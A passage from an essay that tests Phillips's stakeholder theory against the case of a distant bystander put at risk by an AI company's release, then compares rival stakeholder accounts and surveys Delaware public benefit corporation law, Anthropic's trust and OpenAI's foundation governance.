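The reply is less decisive when the risk is so small that imposing it may not violate anyone's rights. Suppose that releasing a system would save 200 jobs and give everyone alive a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from it this year. About eight people would be expected to die, but each person's risk is a thousandth of the level that British safety regulators call broadly acceptable. If the release is permissible on Hansson's test, the jobs can reasonably count in its favour. Phillips doesn't explain how much they should count, the gap that van de Ven noticed.

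So the objection about rank misdescribes Phillips's theory, though it shows that the theory lacks a rule. How often managers would need that rule depends on how small a risk must be before imposing it is no longer a violation.

### Who gets a say?

On Phillips's account, people who contribute to a company should have a say in running it. The woman could die because of one of the company's decisions, but the theory gives her no say.

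Phillips could answer that contributing may be only one way to earn a say. Some of his wording allows this, because in the 2004 article he claims that contributors should have some say without claiming that nobody else should. But under his rule that voice depends on contribution, someone who contributes nothing should have no voice.

A better answer would be that the woman needs a say only over the danger, not over how the company is run. She has no interest in its pay scales or choice of suppliers. Someone who lives near a proposed chemical plant can object to the planning authority without attending the firm's board meetings. Similarly, the woman could be heard by a public body with the power to stop a dangerous release. Phillips could then leave ordinary business decisions to the contributors.

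No public body now represents the woman in this way, and Phillips's view of history makes it hard to count on one. In the 2003 book, he suggests that businesses may be replacing governments as the most powerful institutions in the world, much as governments once replaced the church. He also wonders whether businesses are the only effective social institutions left. If so, a theory of business ethics can't simply leave it to governments to listen to outsiders.

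In *Global Justice and Stakeholding*, Brooks defends the rule that people should have a say where they have a stake. Brooks is writing about what rich countries owe people in severe poverty, but the rule would also give the woman a say in whether an AI company risks her life. If everyone alive has the same stake in avoiding a worldwide catastrophe, a company's 5,000 employees would have less than a millionth of the total say. That may be right for decisions that put everyone's life at risk, but it would be a bad way to set bonuses.

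*If Fairness is the Problem, Is Consent the Solution?* proposes combining a revised principle of fairness with consent. This would help the woman only if the company needed her consent as well as the consent of the people who cooperate with it.

The objection about voice does damage Phillips's theory, but a critic can make it without mentioning bystanders. The rule also gives the mill's cleaner too little say over the tanks that could burn her. Phillips should confine the rule to matters such as how to divide the value the company creates, and give people a say about a danger because they are exposed to it. He could do this and keep the principle of fairness, because a principle about returning benefits does not have to settle who decides about risks.

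### Does the theory reward threats?

The theory may seem to reward people for being dangerous, because a criminal who could steal the AI company's software is a derivative stakeholder and the woman is not. Suppose a shipping company's tankers threaten two fishing villages equally, but only one has enough boats to block the harbour. That village is a derivative stakeholder. The other has a reason to find a way to cause trouble, which will be harder the poorer it is.

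In *A Moral Stakeholder Theory of the Firm*, Attas (2004) argues that power is the wrong basis for stakeholder status. He thinks a theory must identify stakeholders by something morally relevant, such as need, desert, entitlement or a special relationship. He considers it absurd to count competitors as stakeholders. He doubts that managers show any moral concern when they consider other people purely for the sake of profit.

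Phillips can accept nearly all of this, because on his account managers watch the criminal for the sake of the engineers and investors, and the criminal's power gives him no claim of his own. Shopkeepers watch shoplifters more closely than honest customers without respecting them more. If derivative status is not moral standing, the criminal has no moral standing that the woman lacks.

The word "stakeholder" makes this hard to see. Applying it to both the criminal and the engineer but not to the woman looks like a judgment about who matters. Phillips could call derivative stakeholders "parties to watch" without changing the substance of his theory, and much of the offence would disappear.

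The woman would still suffer some practical harm, because managers have limited time and Phillips lets them spend as much of it as necessary on a powerful threat. Suppose the AI company's head of safety works 50 hours a week and spends 35 of them answering a senator's inquiry. She has 15 hours left for all the dangers to people who cannot start an inquiry. Phillips could easily extend his warning about neglecting normative stakeholders to outsiders, who are less able to complain.

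According to Smart, a main feature of ethical stakeholder theory is that managers may not ignore their obligations to a group merely because it is too weak to insist on them. Smart also notes that customers sometimes boycott companies that use child labour, but that the children still need their own standing as employees. Likewise, if an engineer writes a letter on the woman's behalf, or a government sues, the right not to be endangered is still hers, and she would keep it even if both of them lost interest.

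The objection about threats therefore applies to managers who attend only to people with power. It does not refute Phillips's theory, because under that theory power does not give anyone a moral claim that the woman lacks.

### Does the theory add anything?

If general duties protect the woman, stakeholder theory seems to add nothing in the case where the most is at stake. Attas considers the possibility that "stakeholder" is merely a fancy name for ethical concerns that managers should have anyway, even under the shareholder view. The concept would then be "quite dull", a rhetorical device for explaining to morally insensitive managers what their duties are.

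*Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* makes a related criticism of an earlier theory by William Evan and Freeman, which holds that managers have a fiduciary duty to act as the agents of all stakeholders. The paper distinguishes "pure" shareholder theories from "tinged" ones, which put shareholders first but add moral limits, as Goodpaster's does. It argues that Evan and Freeman's side had not adequately defended what distinguishes stakeholder theory from tinged shareholder theories.

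Attas thinks a stakeholder theory can avoid being dull, but only if it is an ethical theory, ignores power, and identifies a limited group of people. Their claims must not be ones that everyone has simply by being a person. They also must not be claims against everybody, because a firm's duty to its stakeholders has to arise from its particular relationship with them.

The normative part of Phillips's theory does well on these conditions. An engineer whose work the company has accepted belongs to a limited group. She has a claim on the company that other people don't have, and she has no such claim on other companies.

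The woman's claim not to be killed is one that anyone could make, so a theory that meets Attas's conditions cannot treat it as a stakeholder's claim. If Phillips included it, he would only be renaming an ordinary duty, and a critic could call his theory redundant. A critic can make that complaint or call the theory monstrous for leaving her claim out, but making both means demanding that the theory include her claim and also criticising it for doing so.

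Attas also argues that the shareholder view can already account for any obligation that comes from a contract. General ethics covers the duty not to kill strangers, and contracts cover the agreed wage. A stakeholder theory therefore has to establish obligations that are special to the people in the relationship and go beyond their contracts. Phillips's principle implies some, such as a return for the engineer's work beyond her contracted hours.

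These obligations matter even when a general duty has settled the main question. Suppose the duty not to endanger people requires the AI company to delay its release, at a cost of $30 million. The company could recover the money by dismissing 300 support staff who cost $100,000 a year each, or by paying its investors $30 million less. The duty to the woman does not settle which option it should choose. Under the principle of fairness, managers should at least compare what the staff and the investors have contributed.

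Stakeholder status may add little on questions of safety, even for those who have it. Smart describes how the American company SC Johnson changed the formula of its food film, Saran Wrap, in 2004. The film had 18 per cent of the market, largely because it contained a chemical that made it better than its rivals in microwaves and at keeping in smells. After concerns arose about the safety and environmental impact of a related chemical, SC Johnson removed the one in Saran Wrap, although it was less of a threat, and lost more than a third of its market share.

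Smart reads this as a decision that customers' health mattered more than shareholders' money, and suggests a general principle that health and safety matter much more than financial concerns. But that principle applies whether or not the people at risk are customers. If the chemical had endangered people living beside an incinerator where used film was burnt, the principle would have applied to them too, even if they had never bought film.

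The redundancy objection therefore damages the claim that stakeholder theory is a complete ethics for companies, which Phillips does not make. The gaps he set out to fill in 1997 all concerned stakeholders, not strangers, and in the 2003 book he calls his work "one brick" in a larger building. Readers who came to stakeholder theory to learn how far a company's responsibilities extend will still need another theory.

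Leaving the gravest duty outside the theory also has a practical drawback. In the 2003 book, Phillips describes what Freeman calls the "separation thesis", the assumption that business and ethics have little to do with each other. Freeman considers it the greatest obstacle to moral decisions in organisations. Smart's counterexample is Coca-Cola going back to a recipe containing cocaine, which would be both a business decision and obviously immoral. A manager who learned business ethics only from stakeholder theory might make a similar mistake, treating fairness to her staff as part of her job but not the danger to strangers.

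The final chapter of Phillips's book is organised around questions for such a manager. She asks why she should manage for stakeholders, who they are, what they want, and how to set priorities among them. She could answer all of these honestly without noticing that her product might kill people who are not stakeholders. She asks only at the end whether the rules of business differ from those of other activities, a question that should remind her that it is wrong to kill people.

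Attas follows a similar order. He gives five steps for implementing his own theory, then reminds readers that everyone, including outsiders, has a right not to be harmed and a right not to be coerced, deceived or exploited in commercial dealings. For an AI company, this reminder should come before the five steps, so that a manager asks whether a decision would endanger anyone before working out what fairness requires.

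### When the danger covers everyone

Clarkson warned against using stakeholder theory to make "a basket big enough to hold the world's misery". Phillips opened the "Stakeholder Legitimacy" chapter of his 2003 book with this warning. It makes sense for misery that a company did not cause and for many small effects. Smart notes that any company that emits carbon has some effect on every living thing, but this hardly gives every living thing a relationship with the company like a shareholder's.

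A critic can reply that these reasons don't apply when a company's product might kill everyone. Phillips built his theory to separate a company's own people from the rest of the world, and that distinction may be the wrong one to draw when the whole world is in danger. Clarkson counted people put at risk by a firm as stakeholders, and evidently did not think this made the category too broad. The woman wants only that the company not risk her life, which is a smaller demand than asking it to end poverty in her country.

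The critic is right that Phillips's distinction is the wrong tool for deciding whether to release the system. Obligations of fairness grow with the benefits a company accepts, but the danger it creates does not necessarily grow with them. A start-up with 12 employees and one investor might build a system as dangerous as anything OpenAI could make. Its obligations of fairness would be few and fairly small, but it would be just as responsible for the danger. In 2004 Phillips questioned whether business had met its responsibilities "in proportion to its rapid increase in power", but his principle does not explain why responsibility should grow with power.

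A duty can be special to one company and still be owed to everyone. Suppose a man digs a deep pit beside a public path. Everybody has a duty not to injure the people who walk there, but only he has to fence the pit, because he dug it. He has to fence it for whoever comes along, including people who have never given him anything. Similarly, the AI company and a bakery must both avoid injuring people, but only the AI company has a duty to make its AI system safe.

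Attas similarly argues that any duty to care for future generations binds everybody, so it isn't a duty to stakeholders. He adds in a note that some businesses may have greater obligations to future people because they are better able to affect them, but that these obligations do not come from the businesses' relationships with stakeholders. This fits the leading AI companies well, since few other businesses could affect whether there are any future people.

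How much of an AI company's ethics lies outside Phillips's theory depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were as small as Häggström's 1 in 10³⁰, managers could reasonably ignore it and spend more time on fairness to staff, customers and investors. At 1 per cent, the danger would dominate any decision about a release, and fairness would mostly affect how to share the losses from waiting. At Aaronson's 2 per cent, people who agree on the size of the risk still disagree about whether to accept it. The principle of fairness could be correct in all these cases, but when the risk was high it would be a much smaller part of what managers had to consider.

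Phillips's reply to the original reductio also depends on how morality treats risk. Other parts of morality protect the woman, as he says, only if they forbid endangering her as well as killing her. If the duty not to harm covered only actual harm, she would have no complaint until she was killed. Phillips would still not have said that she counts for nothing, but the other duties he points to would give her very little protection. The remedy would be a better account of risk, such as Hansson's, rather than stakeholder status.

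## Do other accounts of the stakeholder, or company law, protect bystanders better?

Phillips leaves duties to the woman on the other continent to moral principles outside his theory, and he gives managers no rule for weighing her claim against a stakeholder's. Some theorists count her as a stakeholder, and others have stopped trying to separate stakeholders from everyone else. Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's business are incorporated, requires directors of their type of company to consider the people the company affects.

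### Clarkson's test of risk

In a 1994 conference paper, *A Risk Based Model of Stakeholder Theory*, Max Clarkson treated a stake as something a person could lose, so anyone with nothing at risk has no stake. Voluntary stakeholders have put something of value into the firm, such as their savings or their working lives, and may not get it back. Involuntary stakeholders have put in nothing, but the firm's activities place them at risk.

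Under this definition, the woman is an involuntary stakeholder because the release might kill her, even if she has never written a blog, paid a tax or given a manager cause for concern. A thief who could steal the company's software no longer counts as a stakeholder, because he has power over the company but nothing at risk from it. Many readers will find this a more natural use of the word than Phillips's.

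But companies also impose risks that hardly anyone objects to. If the AI company releases a better system, a rival may lose its customers and go bankrupt. Read literally, Clarkson's test makes the rival an involuntary stakeholder too. To include the woman and exclude the rival, Clarkson would need an account, such as Hansson's, of which risks a company may impose.

In a 1995 article, Clarkson sorted stakeholders by how much the company needs them. The company cannot survive unless primary groups, such as employees and customers, continue to participate. Secondary groups affect the company or are affected by it, but do no business with it. The woman is in a secondary group. A company that set its priorities this way would attend to her last, regardless of what she might lose.

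### Adding consent

In *If Fairness is the Problem, Is Consent the Solution?* (2001), Harry Van Buren tried to repair the principle of fairness by joining a reconstructed version of it to the idea of consent in Donaldson and Dunfee's social contracts theory. He thought the result had consequences for how companies are governed. Consent fills a gap for contributors, because the mill could pay its cleaner a fair wage without ever asking whether she accepts working among badly made tanks.

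Consent helps the woman less. Donaldson and Dunfee hold that staying in a community counts as consent only if people are free to leave it. An engineer who dislikes the risk can resign, but the woman cannot escape a worldwide catastrophe by moving, so the company could never treat her silence as agreement. It would have to ask her and everyone else, which leads back to Hansson's problem that a single refusal could block any release.

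### Values that stakeholder theory cannot capture

Eric Orts and Alan Strudler would not widen the definition. In *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, they grant that the theory is a useful reminder that people other than shareholders have economic interests in a firm. But they think it fails on subjects that do not directly involve people who work in the firm or deal with it. Their main example is the natural environment, and the woman is outside the firm in the same way. They still insist that companies must take such values into account.

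By 2009 Orts and Strudler had concluded that it was time to move on from stakeholder theory and apply basic moral principles directly to business situations. A manager who did this would first ask whether the release wrongs anyone. Phillips and Reichart had claimed only that there might be reasons outside the theory to protect the environment, so Orts and Strudler's "must" gives outsiders a firmer place in the decision.

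They leave the manager with a harder job, though, because she has to find the right principles and work out how they apply without a list of people to start from. She still needs to know what the company owes its engineers in particular, and a principle of fairness is a plausible answer. Phillips could reply that his principle is one of the basic moral principles they want managers to apply. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether to keep the name "stakeholder theory".

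### People whom managers ignore

Other writers are less concerned with the definition of a stakeholder than with whom managers listen to. Bondy and Charles (2018), in *Mitigating Stakeholder Marginalisation with the Relational Self*, begin with a factory owned by Unilever's Indian subsidiary in Kodaikanal, southern India. In March 2001 environmental groups revealed that the company had dumped glass containing mercury at a local scrap yard, and protests closed the factory. In 2006 former workers petitioned the High Court for compensation for damage to their health. On 30 July 2015 Sofia Ashraf posted a rap about the poisoning that had more than a million views within a week. Unilever's chief executive responded on Twitter on 5 August, and in March 2016 the company settled with 591 former workers and family members, citing "humanitarian considerations".

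Bondy and Charles point out that the humanitarian reasons were just as good in 2006, and they cite research finding that managers judge stakeholders mainly by their power. The case fits that finding, but it does not count against Phillips's definition. The workers had contributed their labour, so on his account Unilever owed them a fair return throughout. Calling people stakeholders does little for them if managers can ignore stakeholders without consequence, and the same would be true of the woman under Clarkson's definition.

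Bondy and Charles trace the neglect partly to how theorists picture a company. In much of the literature, managers stand for the organisation, and everyone else is an outsider whose interests managers alone "balance". Drawing on feminist philosophy, Bondy and Charles propose a "relational self", made up of several overlapping identities that a person shares with others. A manager at an AI company might also be a mother, a citizen and one of the people the system could kill. If she thought of herself this way, she might find it harder to treat the woman as a stranger.

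That might well change how managers feel, but it would not give the woman any control over them. The taxi driver in Häggström's example is also in the car when he decides whether to jump the bridge, but sharing the danger doesn't entitle him to decide for his passengers. A sense of common identity also doesn't settle how much a manager should spend on protecting one group of strangers when another group is in danger too.

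### Billions of claims

An account that counts everyone at risk as a stakeholder needs a way to rank billions of claims. Sometimes this is easy. If releasing an AI system carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, all 8 billion people have much the same complaint, and managers don't need to rank them.

It is harder when the risks differ. Suppose the AI company can afford only one of two safety measures:

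- The first would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for each of 10 million people, who live in a country whose power grid the system might shut down.
- The second would remove a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of the 8 billion people in the world.

Each person in the country with the vulnerable grid faces a hundred times as much risk from the grid failure as from the worldwide danger. But the grid measure would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, and the worldwide measure would prevent 8,000. Under Clarkson's test, everyone in both groups is a stakeholder, so the test does not determine which measure to buy. A manager could choose the grid measure to protect the people at greatest individual risk, or the worldwide measure to save more people.

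This doesn't favor Phillips's shorter list, because his managers face the same choice. They have a duty not to endanger people in either group, and they can still afford only one measure. If stakeholder theory leaves strangers out, managers still have to decide whom to protect, without its help.

The shorter list helps with ordinary decisions, such as how to divide bonuses. An inclusive account can handle these decisions equally well if it adds that involuntary stakeholders count only where the company puts them at risk. Clarkson's account and Phillips's would then often recommend the same conduct, provided that managers following Phillips remembered their duties to outsiders.

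### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. It is a for-profit company whose charter must name a benefit to people other than its stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the named public benefit, and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct".

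A person can be materially affected without contributing anything or having any power. The phrase resembles the "affected by" half of Freeman's definition, except that "materially" excludes trivial effects. The subchapter does not define the phrase, and a company might argue that a risk affects nobody until the harm occurs. But a 1 per cent chance of death would surely be material to the woman.

She also seems to be covered by the benefits the two companies have named. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". So the directors of both companies have to consider her, which Phillips's theory does not require.

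### Who can enforce the balance?

She has no claim under the same subchapter. The balancing requirement gives directors no duty to the people whose interests the company materially affects. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less.

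Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion, counting its existing shares at the offer price of $83. Two per cent of that is $22 billion, but since the listing, stockholders need to hold only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. OpenAI is still unlisted, so the 2 per cent rule applies to it. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

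In principle, 24,100 people who feared Anthropic's next system could buy one share each and sue together. Under Delaware's general rule for suits on a company's behalf, they would have to own the shares before the decision they complained about. Delaware defines the people directors must consider by how the company affects them, but it lets only people who have contributed capital sue, which brings back something like Phillips's contribution test.

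The investors would probably lose anyway. A director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the directors read a careful report that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, discuss it for a day, and vote for the release. Aaronson would accept 2 per cent, so a judge could hardly find that nobody of sound judgment would approve. Failing to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, and directors can usually avoid paying damages for lesser faults.

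The woman may not even learn how the directors balanced the competing interests. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the standards for measuring success, and Delaware does not require an independent audit. The company must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

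Many legal scholars are therefore sceptical of the form. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes their doubt that the form can hold directors to account if they "sell out the stakeholders". Some scholars also call it nearly redundant, because judges already defer to directors of ordinary companies who choose to consider people other than shareholders.

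The public benefit form does make a difference when a company is for sale. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not get the highest reasonable price. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Under a public benefit charter, they could have taken that concern into account.

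So the form permits directors to protect the woman at the stockholders' expense. That answers Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money, because the stockholders bought their shares on these terms. But directors also have wide discretion to put profit first, so her safety depends heavily on who the directors are.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to influence that choice through a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees are independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Since the listing, the board has had seven seats:

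- The trust elects three directors.
- The other shareholders elect three. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of these votes through a single special share.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee has to agree to the choice, and the founders are likely to control that committee.

The trust has a majority of the board only if the founders accept its seventh director, although some reports say it has one already. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to work through the directors. Gadinis doubts that it could always remove a majority of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from a close reading of the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, although the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had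 left.

The founders might protect the woman better than ordinary investors would. Anthropic's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The filing also warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests. But thezvi reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and the woman may most need a shared slowdown.

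She can't hold the trustees to their task either. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who neglects them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries, so nobody can sue on behalf of "humanity". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the arrangement before the listing, when the company and groups of large stockholders could enforce the trust. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but according to the chapter, they probably wouldn't sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

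### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's charter contains a stricter rule. On questions of safety and security, the board must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, according to CNA. Delaware's statute would let directors weigh a $2 billion saving against the woman's life, but under OpenAI's charter the saving should not count at all. The mission is broad, however, and the rule would not stop a director who sincerely thought that an early release benefits humanity.

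A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The arrangement rests partly on a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required the Foundation to add a director who is not on the company's board within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

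The critics object that the other nine have to serve the mission as directors of the Foundation while seeking higher valuations as directors of the company. The overlap at least gives people with a duty to the mission a say in the company's decisions, but it also means that these nine largely supervise themselves.

Usually, only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. California's attorney general may therefore press the Foundation to keep to its mission, but the woman has no more control over whether he does so than she has over his lawsuit against OpenAI.

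### Pressure from contributors

Even well-chosen directors may be unable to stand by their decisions. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and investors also applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows how much power contributors have over a board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that the reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust, so this is not a clear case of profit overriding safety.

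*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such contributors "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large interest in the company's profits. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from superstakeholders, whose skills and computers the companies cannot do without. On Phillips's account, superstakeholders are normative stakeholders who have contributed a great deal, so his rule would give them a correspondingly large say. Many of them would also profit from an early release, though the July 2026 letter shows that they need not all press for the same thing.

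Outsiders who want to sue have to rely on law other than the balancing requirement. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. A court could rule on that allegation without deciding who a company's stakeholders are.
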